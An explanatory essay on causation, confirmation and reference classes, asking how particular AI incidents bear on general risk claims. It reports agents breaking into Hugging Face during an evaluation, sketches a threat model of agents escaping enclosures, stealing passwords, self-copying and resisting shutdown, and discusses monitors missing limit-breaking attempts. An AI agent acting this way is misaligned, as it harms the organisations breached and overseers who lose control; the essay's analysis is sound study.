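# Can general claims about AI risk be tested against particular incidents?

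## General claims, particular events and what counts as a test

Most claims about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are general and concern kinds of system and kinds of harm, for example that recruitment software discriminates or that very capable systems will resist correction. The evidence for and against them consists of particular events. Whether such events can confirm or refute general claims is a question for the philosophy of science, and regulators, insurers and safety engineers face it whenever they try to learn from an accident.

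One general claim about AI risk is that AI agents trained to pursue goals will break limits set on them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by its own actions, such as running commands on a computer. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in fits the claim but does not establish it, because the claim covers agents that book flights as well as agents on a hacking test. The claim is also about a cause, training to pursue goals, and someone who knows only that the break-in happened cannot rule out a different cause, such as a badly built enclosure. The break-in also doesn't show how many other agents working that week kept to their limits.

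### Types, tokens and incidents

Philosophers distinguish type-level claims, which link a kind of cause to a kind of effect, from claims about token events, which are particular, dated occurrences. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is type-level, whereas "the drought caused the famine" is about one drought and one famine. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives both examples. It also gives an example of a general claim that is true even though most instances don't fit it. Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although most individual mosquitoes don't. So a thousand well-behaved agents would not by themselves refute the claim that goal-trained agents break limits.

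*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the MIT Risk Repository, a list of 967 risks drawn from 43 published frameworks, with the AI Incident Database, a public archive that held 869 incidents in January 2025. The repository lists types of risk and the database lists particular events, so the team first had to decide which type each incident belonged to. They used a language model to classify every incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. To check this method, they ran the model on the repository's own risks, which people had already sorted by hand, and its categories matched theirs 83% of the time. The team did not regard all the mismatches as errors, because many risks fit more than one category. Classifying an event therefore takes judgment, and reasonable people will sometimes classify the same event differently.

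In its core sense, an incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. It is unsettled whether the term also covers events that nearly caused harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes events that "could plausibly lead" to such harm, including near misses, as hazards. The European Union's AI Act also requires actual harm for a "serious incident", as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of competing definitions.

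Academic and independent definitions tend to be wider. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. According to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), the database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The events are "alleged" because the editors record what public sources report and do not adjudicate every factual claim. Two American state laws also depart from the official pattern. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" to include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is harmed, as long as the way it does so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation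 designed to elicit it does not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, adopts the same definition.

These choices affect which events are available for testing a claim. Atherton and McGregor accept a near harm only where something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't. This rule is sensible for an archive of harms, but it excludes good evidence about whether agents try to break limits, such as an agent's failed attempt to break out of its enclosure.

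A failed attempt of this kind is a precursor, an event that completes some, but not all, of the steps leading to a more serious harm. The nearest official term is the OECD's "hazard", but it is much broader because it covers ongoing circumstances as well as events. An incident can also be a precursor. For example, a break-in harms its victim and may also be a step toward something worse.

Calling an incident a stage on the way to a harm requires a threat model, which describes the steps by which the harm would come about and who or what would take them. The same event can be a precursor under one threat model and irrelevant under another. A simple threat model for runaway agents might have four steps: an agent finds a gap in its enclosure, obtains passwords for outside computers, copies itself onto them, and keeps running when its operators try to shut it down. An agent that has slipped out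 and stolen passwords has completed the first two. Under a different threat model, in which criminals direct agents to empty bank accounts, the same theft has a different place in the sequence and the agent's own inclinations hardly matter.

### Four forms of a risk claim

"Agents will break limits" can mean at least four things, and some disagreements about whether an event has proved it arise because people have different meanings in mind. The examples below, with invented figures and dates, show how the meanings differ.

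| Form | What it asserts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility claim | Something of a given kind can happen | An AI agent can break out of an enclosure that its developer believed secure |
| Tendency claim | A kind of cause promotes a kind of effect, with exceptions allowed | Training agents to pursue goals makes them more apt to break limits |
| Rate claim | How often an effect occurs within a stated class of cases | Agents on week-long coding tasks break a limit in one run out of 1,000 |
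| Forecast | A stated event will happen, by a date or under a stated condition | By the end of 2028 an agent that has broken a limit will cause a death |

One instance proves a possibility claim. If an agent has broken out of such an enclosure, then agents can, and people can only dispute whether the developer really believed the enclosure was secure and whether a person was directing the agent. No amount of good behaviour refutes a possibility claim, which is one reason people complain that claims about AI risk are unfalsifiable. Proving that an event is possible also shows little about how large the risk is. *Article 3* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's site, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a possible event may have any probability above zero.

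A single instance can support a tendency claim, but how strongly depends on how often such events happen without the supposed cause. If agents without goal-directed training broke out of enclosures just as often as agents with it, a break-out by a goal-trained agent would be no evidence that the training contributed to it.

A single event can't establish a rate without a count of the opportunities for it to happen. Aviation can use passenger miles, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. One break-out in 100 runs of an agent would be alarming and one in ten million much less so, but the news report could be the same in both cases. Without the number of runs, the event shows little more than that the rate is above zero. Even with that number, the estimate is imprecise. If exactly one of 100 independent runs ended in a break-out, the usual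 95% confidence interval would extend from about 0.03% to about 5.4%.

The numerator can also be hard to define. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from a single model across many deployments. The 869 incidents that Rao and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database were based on 4,406 media reports, so counting each report as an event would give about five times as many.

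Forecasts are the easiest claims to score. A forecast is true if an event meets its stated terms before the deadline, and false if none does. A break-in that kills nobody leaves the 2028 example unresolved, although it may reasonably change someone's estimate of how it will turn out. A forecast can come true without supporting the general claim behind it, if people who rejected that claim expected the event just as confidently.

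### Confirmation as a comparison of hypotheses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation distinguishes two senses of "confirm". In one, evidence confirms a hypothesis if, given the evidence, the hypothesis is more likely true than not. In the other, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. A patient who tests positive for a very rare disease may still probably be healthy, but the result has made the disease more likely than it was. The second sense is the useful one for single events, because hardly any single event will make a broad claim about AI probable by itself.

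Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false; a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

odds of H given E = odds of H before E × [probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false]

The quantity in square brackets is the Bayes factor for H against its negation. More generally, a Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a measure of how much better the hypothesis predicted the evidence than its negation did. On this account, an observation tests a claim only if the probabilities of its possible outcomes depend on whether the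 claim is true.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let H be the claim that training agents to pursue goals makes them much more likely to break limits. An observer gives H a probability of 10%. The evidence E is that at least one agent at one company breaks out of its enclosure during the year. The observer thinks E has a probability of 50% if H is true and 20% if H is false, because enclosures sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. The Bayes factor is 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5. If a break-out occurs, the observer's odds on H, which were 1 to 9, are multiplied by 2.5. The new odds are 2.5 to 9, a probability of about 22%. This is more than double the original probability, but the observer should still think H is probably false.

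Suppose instead that the year passes without a break-out. The probability of that was 50% if H is true and 80% if H is false, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.625 and lowers the observer's probability for H from 10% to about 6.5%. If an event would raise a claim's probability, its failure to occur must lower it, though possibly by a tiny amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a psychiatrist who breaks this rule by reading a child's report of abuse as a sign of the father's guilt, when a denial would have been read the same way. Anyone who takes an agent's misbehaviour as evidence of danger, and good behaviour in the same test as evidence that the agent is hiding something dangerous, makes the same mistake. They could consistently hold that good behaviour is very weak evidence of safety, perhaps because the agent could tell it was under test.

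Two people can agree on the Bayes factor and still reach very different probabilities. With a factor of 2.5, someone who starts at 1% moves to about 2.5%, and someone who starts at 50% moves to about 71%. Scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree how probable each result is under each hypothesis, which leaves only the starting probabilities to dispute. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face aren't designed to separate one hypothesis from another, so people can disagree both about the starting probabilities and about how probable the event was under each hypothesis.

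A surprising event is evidence about H only if its probability depends on whether H is true. Suppose an elaborate break-out had a probability of one in 1,000 if H is true. If it also had a probability of one in 1,000 if H is false, the Bayes factor is 1 and the observer's probability for H stays at 10%. If the second probability were instead one in 20,000, the Bayes factor would be 20 and the observer's probability for H would rise to about 69%.

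An instance of a generalisation can even count against it. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, gives an example in which we know that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random, and it is a black crow. That result is about ten times as probable in the second world, so it is good evidence that not all crows are black.

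The same reasoning could apply to a company that claims its monitors catch every attempt by an agent to break a limit. Suppose that a million runs included either 100 attempts, all of which the monitors caught, or 1,001 attempts, of which they missed one. An auditor picks a run at random and finds an attempt that the monitors caught. This result is about ten times as likely in the second case, so it favours the case in which the monitors missed an attempt, even though taken alone it looks like a success for them.

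## How a causal claim about a type relates to single cases

Suppose investigators establish that an AI agent escaped its sandbox because of how its developer had trained it. That is a token claim, which is about a single case, whereas the claim that goal-directed training makes agents more likely to break limits is a type-level claim, which is about agents in general. How much we can learn about other agents from this one depends on how the two kinds of claim are related, and philosophers hold three main views on this.

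### Three views of the connection

David Lewis and Daniel Hausman start from token causes and treat a type-level claim as a generalisation about them. On this view, "smoking causes cancer" means that, in general, people's smoking causes their cancers. Hausman argues in *Causal Generalizations and Agency* (1998) that causes and effects are events, and that kinds and properties are not events, so only particular people's smoking can cause anything, not smoking in general. He defended the same position in *Causal Relata* (2005).

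A causal claim about a type, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", has to be a loose generalisation about single cases, like "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though it is hard to say exactly what sort. *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (Hitchcock 1995) considers two more exact readings. "Every smoker's smoking gives them lung cancer" is false, because most smokers never develop it. "Someone's smoking has given them lung cancer" is true but too weak. Jim Fixx's last run caused his death, and nobody concludes that jogging causes death. Similarly, a single proven case of training causing a break-out could be typical of goal-trained agents, or it could be an exception, like Fixx's last run.

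David Hume, John Stuart Mill, Carl Hempel and Donald Davidson explain single cases of causation by general regularities. On their view, Chris's smoking caused his cancer at least partly because smoking causes cancer in general, and Chris smoked and got cancer. Hume required that events like the cause always be followed by events like the effect. Davidson required only that some law cover the two events under some description, even if nobody knows which law or which description. Elizabeth Anscombe objected that philosophers kept assuming that single cases depend on regularities without giving any reason to believe it. The approach still has defenders. For example, *Hume-Russell Causation in Lieu of Actual Causation* (Tsai 2026) uses type causation as the basis for attributing causes in single cases.

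Ellery Eells thought that type-level and token-level causation do not depend on each other. *Token-level probabilistic causation* (Eells 1991) treats token causation as a relation between events that actually occur and type causation as a relation between properties, and gives each its own theory. Eells also held that probabilistic causal claims about one level imply very little, if anything, about the other. If he was right, people who cite incidents as evidence for general claims about AI, or cite general claims to explain incidents, need a further argument to connect the two.

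Elliott Sober draws a similar distinction in his half of *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, an exchange with David Papineau. He counts smoking as a positive causal factor for heart attacks in a population if it raises the chance of one in every combination of background factors, such as diet and exercise. This is neither necessary nor sufficient for Harry's smoking to have caused his heart attack. If smoking raised the risk for people like Harry but lowered it for others, it would not be a positive factor in the whole population, yet it might still have caused Harry's heart attack. Smoking could also be a positive factor in a population where nobody smokes, and where it therefore causes no heart attacks.

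### The standard cases

Philosophers test these views on the same few examples, which are collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Michael Scriven's example, you reach for your cigarettes, knock over an ink bottle and stain the carpet. Your reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not cause carpet stains in general. In Deborah Rosen's example, a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one, although hitting a tree usually makes a hole-in-one less likely.

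Lewis and Hausman can accept both cases, because they can say that one freak event doesn't make a generalisation. The cases are awkward for anyone who thinks that token causes are instances of type-level ones, because in each the token cause exists but the matching type-level claim is false. Davidson can reply that "reaching for cigarettes" is only one description of what happened, and that the event does belong to a reliable pattern when described as "knocking an open ink bottle over a carpet".

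Davidson's answer matters in practice even if his metaphysics is wrong. "A goal-trained agent broke out" and "a program with network access found an unpatched server" could describe the same event, and perhaps only the second describes a pattern that will recur. Investigators who have found the cause of an incident still have to work out which description of that cause generalises, a problem close to choosing a reference class.

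Eells gives the example that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one. If type-level claims generalise about token causes, this claim seems to have nothing to generalise about. Appealing to regularities among actual events doesn't help either. Because nobody has drunk a quart of plutonium, it is trivially true that everyone who has drunk one died, and also that everyone who has drunk one survived.

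Hausman's position is compatible with the example if the generalisation covers possible cases as well as actual ones, so that it describes what plutonium would do to anyone who drank it. Many ordinary generalisations work this way. A fuse can be accurately labelled as blowing at 13 amps even if it is never used. But type-level claims are then no longer based on events that have happened. Someone who holds this view can't object that a claim about AI is empty merely because its instances lie in the future, though they can fairly ask how anyone knows what the possible cases would be like.

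### The boulder and the missing alternative

Eells's case for independence relied heavily on examples in which a particular cause seems to have the opposite effect from others of its type. Hitchcock takes one from the statistician I. J. Good. Moriarty is about to push a boulder at Sherlock Holmes, with a 90% chance of killing him. Watson gets there first but can't see Holmes, so he shoves the boulder in a random direction, which cuts the chance to 10%. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. Pushes like Watson's seem to prevent deaths, yet Watson's push caused this one. If "cause" and "prevent" are opposites, perhaps the general statement and the particular one are about different relations.

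Hitchcock thinks the statements clash because they assume different alternatives. Watson's push lowered the chance of death from 90% to 10% compared with Moriarty's push, but raised it from practically nothing to 10% compared with nobody pushing. Either comparison can be made for the type of event or for the single case. His best evidence is that people will also say "Holmes died despite Watson's push", which conflicts just as sharply with "Watson's push caused his death". Both of those claims are about the single case, so the difference between types and single cases can't explain why they conflict.

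Ordinary type-level claims also depend on what the cause is compared with. Smoking one pack a day causes lung cancer compared with smoking none, but in a country where nearly everyone smokes two packs, a health official could truthfully say that smoking one prevents it compared with smoking two. Similarly, "Training agents to pursue goals makes them more apt to break limits" is incomplete until the alternative is specified. It might be true compared with training them only to imitate people, and false compared with training them to pursue goals without any penalty for breaking rules. Two people who disagree about whether a break-out confirms the claim may have different alternatives in mind.

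Sober described a harder pair of cases. A squirrel kicks a golf ball that was rolling towards the cup, which lowers its chance of going in, but the ball ricochets and drops in. A gardener sprays a healthy plant with defoliant, which lowers its chance of survival, but the plant survives. We say that the kick caused the ball to go in but not that the spray caused the plant to survive, even though the probabilities can be identical. Sober concluded that probabilities alone probably can't define token causation. Hitchcock compares the plant with the boulder case and again finds the difference in the alternatives. Holmes would almost certainly have lived if nobody had pushed the boulder, but the story of the plant includes no alternative in which it almost certainly dies. If the gardener had nearly bought a 99% effective spray but chose a 90% effective one to save money, it would be natural to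 say that using the weaker spray caused the plant to survive.

Eells's separate theory of token causes follows the probability of the effect through time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time*, he would say that the golfer's bad stroke caused the hole-in-one because the chance of success rose once the ball was flying towards that particular tree. According to the entry, these may not be the most natural probabilities to assign. Hitchcock raises the stronger objection that Eells would have to deny that Watson's push caused Holmes's death if the boulder had rolled the way Watson intended and killed Holmes by an unlikely bounce. Few people's intuitions distinguish cases that finely.

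Hitchcock's diagnosis seems the better one, and it removes the main reason for thinking that incidents and general claims are unrelated, though it doesn't reduce either to the other. He links them through a condition of uniformity, which requires that two people who are alike in every other relevant respect have the same chance of lung cancer if they smoke the same amount. Where that condition fails, there is no single effect of smoking on lung cancer, only its effect on David and its effect on Mary. The condition is easier to meet for AI agents in one respect, since a developer can run exact copies. It is much less likely to hold between different companies' models, or between this year's models and next year's.

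### From the type to the single case

Even if the two levels were as separate as Eells thought, one could still be evidence about the other. Sober, who believed in two concepts of cause, proposed a "Connecting Principle" for exactly this purpose. If C is a causal factor for E of strength m in a population, and a C was followed by an E in that population, then the support for "this C caused this E" equals m. He measures strength by the difference that C makes to the probability of E, averaged over background conditions:

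m = sum over backgrounds B of [P(E given C and B) − P(E given B without C)] × P(B)

Suppose two infected people enter a town and a third person later falls ill. If one newcomer is much more contagious than the other, the principle favours that newcomer as the source. Sober says to choose the population using everything known about the case, so for Harry one looks at people of his age, weight and diet. Sober was far from sure that the principle was right as it stood. Papineau, in his reply, saw no need for a separate concept of token cause. He held that Harry's smoking caused his heart attack if it raised the chance of one in Harry's actual circumstances, and that if his cholesterol also raised that chance, both were causes.

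Sober also warns against confusing what caused an event with what the event is evidence for. Smoking might be a stronger cause of heart attacks than high cholesterol, while nearly all smokers exercise hard, which protects them. If Harry smoked and had high cholesterol, smoking would be the better candidate for the cause of his heart attack. But if we knew only that he had a heart attack, it would be better evidence that he had high cholesterol than that he smoked. Developers might similarly keep their most strongly goal-trained agents in their best enclosures. A break-out by an unidentified agent could then be evidence that the agent did not have goal-directed training, even if that training is the stronger cause of break-outs.

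Courts face the same step from type to token when somebody claims that a chemical made them ill. Lawyers call the type-level question "general causation" and the token question "specific causation". Sanders (2009) notes that every injury case requires proof of both, though the same evidence often proves both. When a passenger breaks a leg in a car crash, for example, there is usually no other candidate cause. Cases involving toxic substances are harder. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, explains that the evidence that a substance can cause a disease comes from studies of groups, and that proving this is not enough to settle an individual's case.

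A simple formula, the excess-risk formula, bridges part of the gap. Let RR, the relative risk, be the risk of harm with the cause divided by the risk without it. Then, among cases of harm where the cause was present, the share that would not have occurred without it is

1 − 1/RR

In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 goal-trained agents break a limit, compared with 10 of 1,000 otherwise similar agents without that training, so the risk ratio (RR) is 3. About ten of the 30 would have broken a limit anyway, so the training accounts for the other 20, a share of 1 − 1/RR = 2/3. If an auditor picks one of the 30 at random and knows nothing else about it, the probability that its training made the difference is 2/3. An RR of 2 would give a probability of 1/2, and an RR of 1.1 about 9%.

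Within a single background, the formula equals Sober's measure (the difference the cause makes to the probability of the harm) divided by the probability of the harm when the cause is present. Sober preferred differences to ratios because a factor that raises a probability from 0.25 to 0.75 seems more powerful than one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003. His measure gives 0.5 for the first and 0.002 for the second, while the relative risk is 3 and the formula gives 2/3 in both cases. The formula is more useful for explaining a rare harm that has already happened, because a cause can be responsible for most of the break-outs among agents exposed to it even if nearly all of those agents remain harmless.

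The answer of 2/3 depends on several assumptions. One is that RR measures the effect of the cause and not some other difference between the groups. If the developer gave goal-trained agents all the hacking tasks, the figure of 30 in 1,000 might be due to the tasks.

The formula also assumes that the cause never prevents the harm. Suppose the training stops five of the ten agents that would otherwise have broken a limit. Then only five of the 30 that broke a limit would have done so without the training, so the training is responsible for 25 and the right answer is 5/6. If it stopped all ten, it would be responsible for all 30. So 2/3 is a minimum when the comparison is fair but the training may also stop some agents from breaking a limit.

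"Would not have happened without it" also covers fewer cases than "was caused by it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a terminally ill patient whose death is caused by an accidental morphine overdose before her disease can kill her. But a study that followed such patients for long enough would find them all dead with or without overdoses, so the formula would give zero. An agent that breaks out on Monday because of its training would likewise go uncounted if a software fault would have let it out on Tuesday.

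Finally, the auditor must have no relevant information beyond membership of the group. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) point out in *Degrees of Token Causality* that the same meal can have opposite effects on different people's blood glucose, so nobody can simply assign the average effect to Jane's lunch on Tuesday. Two-thirds is a starting point for an investigation, and evidence in the agent's logs might move the estimate close to zero or one.

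### From single cases to a network of types

Gebharter and Hüttemann (2023), in *Causal Bayes Nets and Token-Causation*, work in the opposite direction and ask how facts about token causes could give rise to a causal Bayes net. Such a net is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, combined with probabilities for each variable. Scientists use these nets for type-level reasoning, such as predicting how a change in smoking habits would affect cancer rates.

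Their example has a general, a hitman, a backup and a bomb under a building. They consider every system of this kind that the laws of nature allow, with the background conditions held fixed. For example, in some systems the general gives no order, and in some the hitman fails to press the button. The first step is to identify causes. One variable is a type-level cause of another if, in at least one of the possible systems, some value of it is a token cause of some value of the other. The second step is to separate direct causes from indirect ones. Once we know whether the hitman and the backup pressed their buttons, the general's order makes no further difference to the probability of an explosion. The order is therefore an indirect cause, and in the causal diagram only the two buttons have arrows to the explosion.

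Because the procedure covers possible systems, it can handle the example of the quart of plutonium. But it also requires very little for an arrow. Reaching for cigarettes would count as a cause of carpet stains, since there is a possible system in which it causes one. If investigators have correctly traced a single break-out to an agent's training, that is enough to identify training as a cause of break-outs in this sense, but not to establish the tendency claim. An arrow doesn't show how strong an influence is, or even whether it promotes or prevents the effect. Those facts depend on probabilities, which can't be determined from one event.

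The procedure yields a usable network only under three assumptions. First, only one smallest set of causes makes the remaining causes irrelevant. Second, as is usual for such networks, each variable is probabilistically independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are known. Third, a direct token cause makes some difference to the probabilities. Under these assumptions, Gebharter and Hüttemann find that rival theories of token causation nearly always produce the same network, so researchers can reason about types without first settling what a token cause is.

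A causal network is a poor guide to what caused a single event. If Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a vase, and one hit is enough to break it, the network has an arrow from each throw to the breakage, whichever stone arrives first. Finding out who broke the vase requires details that the network leaves out, such as the timing. Similarly, investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not work out its cause from a network alone if it had arrows to "break-out" from both "goal-directed training" and "faulty enclosure".

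### Effects that cancel out

The assumption that a cause changes the probability of its effect can fail, as Germund Hesslow's birth-control example shows. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of 1,000 women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and 2% of those, or ten women, develop a thrombosis. Of 1,000 women who take the pill, none become pregnant, but the pill causes a thrombosis in ten. The rates are identical, so RR is 1 and the excess-risk formula gives zero, even though the pill caused every thrombosis in the group that took it.

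The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hitchcock's remedy, which is to distinguish a cause's net effect from its component effects along particular paths. The pill has no net effect on thrombosis but has a harmful component effect. In a single case, one can often recover the component effect by looking at events between the cause and the effect. The encyclopedia also describes Igal Kvart's theory, which takes these events into account. Given that a particular woman did not become pregnant, taking the pill did raise her chance of a thrombosis.

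Goal-directed training could plausibly have effects that cancel out. It might make agents more persistent when they meet an obstacle, which would lead them to break more limits, and also better at finding a permitted route, which would lead them to break fewer. The incident rate could then stay flat while the danger from persistence grew. A flat rate would be evidence against the claim that training makes agents break more limits overall, but hardly any evidence against the claim that it leads them to break limits by making them more persistent. Anyone who makes a tendency claim should say whether it is about the net effect or about one path, because different evidence would refute each. The claim about one path also matters more for the future if something, such as a change in the tasks, might remove the benefit and leave the harm.

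### Claims that have no instances yet

Many of the most serious claims about AI resemble the one about plutonium. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so "AI systems of such a kind would escape human control" has no instances. Such a claim can still be true on any of the three views, provided that generalisations and laws may cover possible cases. It can also have support, but only from something other than its own instances.

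In his version of the plutonium case, Hitchcock writes that eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death because of facts about human physiology and the physics of nuclear chain reactions. Those facts have a great many instances of their own, which can support the causal claim. *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* (Strevens 2012) offers a reading that fits this case well, on which causal generalisations state what follows from the working of some mechanism. If that is right, evidence about the mechanism is evidence for the generalisation, even if no one has seen the mechanism run from start to finish.

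Evidence about a wider class of cases can also support a causal claim. *Self-Proving Causation* (Abraham, 2013) discusses a 1998 decision by an American appeals court about a patient who developed a disease after receiving an excessive dose of a drug. Nobody had known the drug to cause that disease, but the court accepted the evidence of causation as legally sufficient because overdoses of prescription drugs often increase the risk of harm. This is weaker evidence than the physics of uranium. It gives some reason to suspect an overdose when a patient falls ill, but it doesn't show that this drug can cause this disease. An argument that AI agents could escape control altogether because they have broken small limits has the same weakness, unless something shows that the same mechanism is at work in both.

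Evidence for each step in a type-level causal claim may not support the whole claim, because one type of event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. Hitchcock recalls a group of Princeton alumni who opposed giving students contraceptives because, they said, access to contraception causes sexual activity and sexual activity causes pregnancy. He grants both premises but gives numbers on which access makes pregnancy less likely. Without access, 40% of students are sexually active and 40% of those use contraception. With access, 50% are active and 80% of those use it. The chance of pregnancy for an active student is 5% with contraception and 70% without. Access then lowers the overall chance of pregnancy from 17.6% to 9%, even though both premises are true. Similarly, greater capability might help AI agents find gaps in their enclosures, and finding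 gaps might lead to break-outs, yet break-outs might become rarer because developers use the same capability to close the gaps first.

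## Which class of cases an event belongs to

The excess-risk formula gave a two-in-three chance that training made the difference, but only because the auditor knew nothing about the agent except that it was goal-trained. A real agent also belongs to many other groups, such as agents from one company, agents on hacking tasks and agents that ran on a Tuesday, and agents in some of these groups break limits more often than agents in others. A reference class is the group of cases someone uses to estimate a probability for a particular case. The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many such groups, the frequencies in them differ, and nothing in the case itself determines which group is the right one to use.

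### From Venn to Hájek

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, and *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces the passage from the 1876 edition. If eight out of ten men aged fifty live to 61, then John Smith, who is fifty, seems to have an 80% chance of doing so. But Smith also has consumption and comes from a northern climate, and the survival rates for consumptives and for northerners may be quite different. Venn thought the choice among these classes was "to a great extent arbitrary", because there is no logical reason to prefer one.

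Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, proposed in 1949 using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this rule but says only relevant attributes should narrow the class. The rule works well when one class lies inside another. If Smith is a fifty-year-old man with consumption, good figures for such men are a better guide to his case than figures for all fifty-year-old men.

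The rule fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Franklin repeats an example from the 1950s about a man called Jones, who is a Texan and a philosopher. 99% of Texans are millionaires, only 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. The two classes therefore give nearly certain but contradictory answers about whether Jones is a millionaire. Franklin writes that the problem of how to combine these answers "unfortunately is unsolved".

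Many philosophers saw this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the rival views have the same defect. On the classical view, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, and someone has to decide how to divide them up. On the logical view, it measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, so it varies with the evidence chosen. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and people can describe the set-up behind a single event in more or less detail.

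Subjectivists, who hold that probabilities are degrees of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek objects that they then leave unclear why anyone should act on probabilities. If they require beliefs to fit the known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection to a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients, since doctors would still have to decide which objective considerations should shape those beliefs.

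Hájek split the problem in two. The metaphysical part asks what *the* probability is that Smith reaches 61, and he thought that this question was incomplete. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones from them:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B)

Hájek instead treats conditional probability as basic, so a probability always belongs to an event under a stated condition. A fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads given that someone tosses it, even if nobody can say how probable a toss is. Smith's chance given that he is fifty and his chance given that he has consumption are separate facts that don't conflict. Hájek concedes that his proposal doesn't solve the epistemological part of the problem, which is how to decide which of these facts Smith's insurer should rely on.

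### One breach in three classes

Suppose an AI agent gets out of an isolated computer system during a safety evaluation and into another organisation's computers. All the figures in this table are invented and cover the same year.

| Reference class | Cases | Cases that reached another organisation's computers | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety evaluations of agents | 2,000 | 4 | 1 in 500 |
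| All agent runs, including evaluations | 20,000,000 | 5 | 1 in 4 million |
| Failures of isolated computer systems, with or without AI | 50 | 10 | 1 in 5 |

The same breach counts once in every row, but the highest rate is 800,000 times the lowest. All the rates are valid, but they suit different purposes. An engineer planning another evaluation of the same kind would use 1 in 500. A security officer who has just learned that an isolated system has failed, and wonders whether the problem has spread, would use 1 in 5.

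The rate for all agent runs is harder to use because it combines evaluations with other runs, which have a very different breach rate. Four of the five breaches happened in evaluations, and the other 19,998,000 runs produced only one, a rate of about 1 in 20 million. If the company doubled its evaluations next year and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise to about 1 in 2.2 million, even though no agent had become more dangerous. None of these figures applies directly to the first evaluation of a much stronger model, which belongs to a narrower class with no past cases.

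### Two partial remedies

A critic of the company could truthfully quote 1 in 500, and the company 1 in 4 million. Courts often face this problem. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and wants to show that the spill doubled her risk. She would want the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, since their background risk is low. The defendant would point out that she smokes. A class defined by every known fact about her would contain only her, which is too few people to calculate a risk from.

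Cheng proposes treating the choice of a class as the choice of a statistical model. Someone who wants to predict students' grades from their hours of study can draw a straight line through the data, or a wavy curve that passes closer to every point. The wavy curve fits the existing students better but predicts new ones worse, because it also fits random noise. A very narrow reference class has the same fault, and a very broad one is like a straight line that misses a real bend in the data.

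Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity. One that Cheng recommends is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and L is the highest probability that the model can give to the observed data. A lower score is better. With the invented figures above, a model with one breach rate for all agent runs scores 164.0. A model with separate rates for evaluations and for other runs scores 97.3, which is much better despite the extra rate. If someone instead splits the runs by whether they began in an odd or an even minute, and finds three breaches in one half and two in the other, the model scores 165.8, slightly worse than the model with one rate.

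This method improves on intuition, but Cheng acknowledges that it only lets us pick the better of two proposed classes, because nobody knows how to find the best model of anything. That is enough for a court with two parties, but it helps less in an open-ended argument about AI, where the best class may be one that nobody has proposed.

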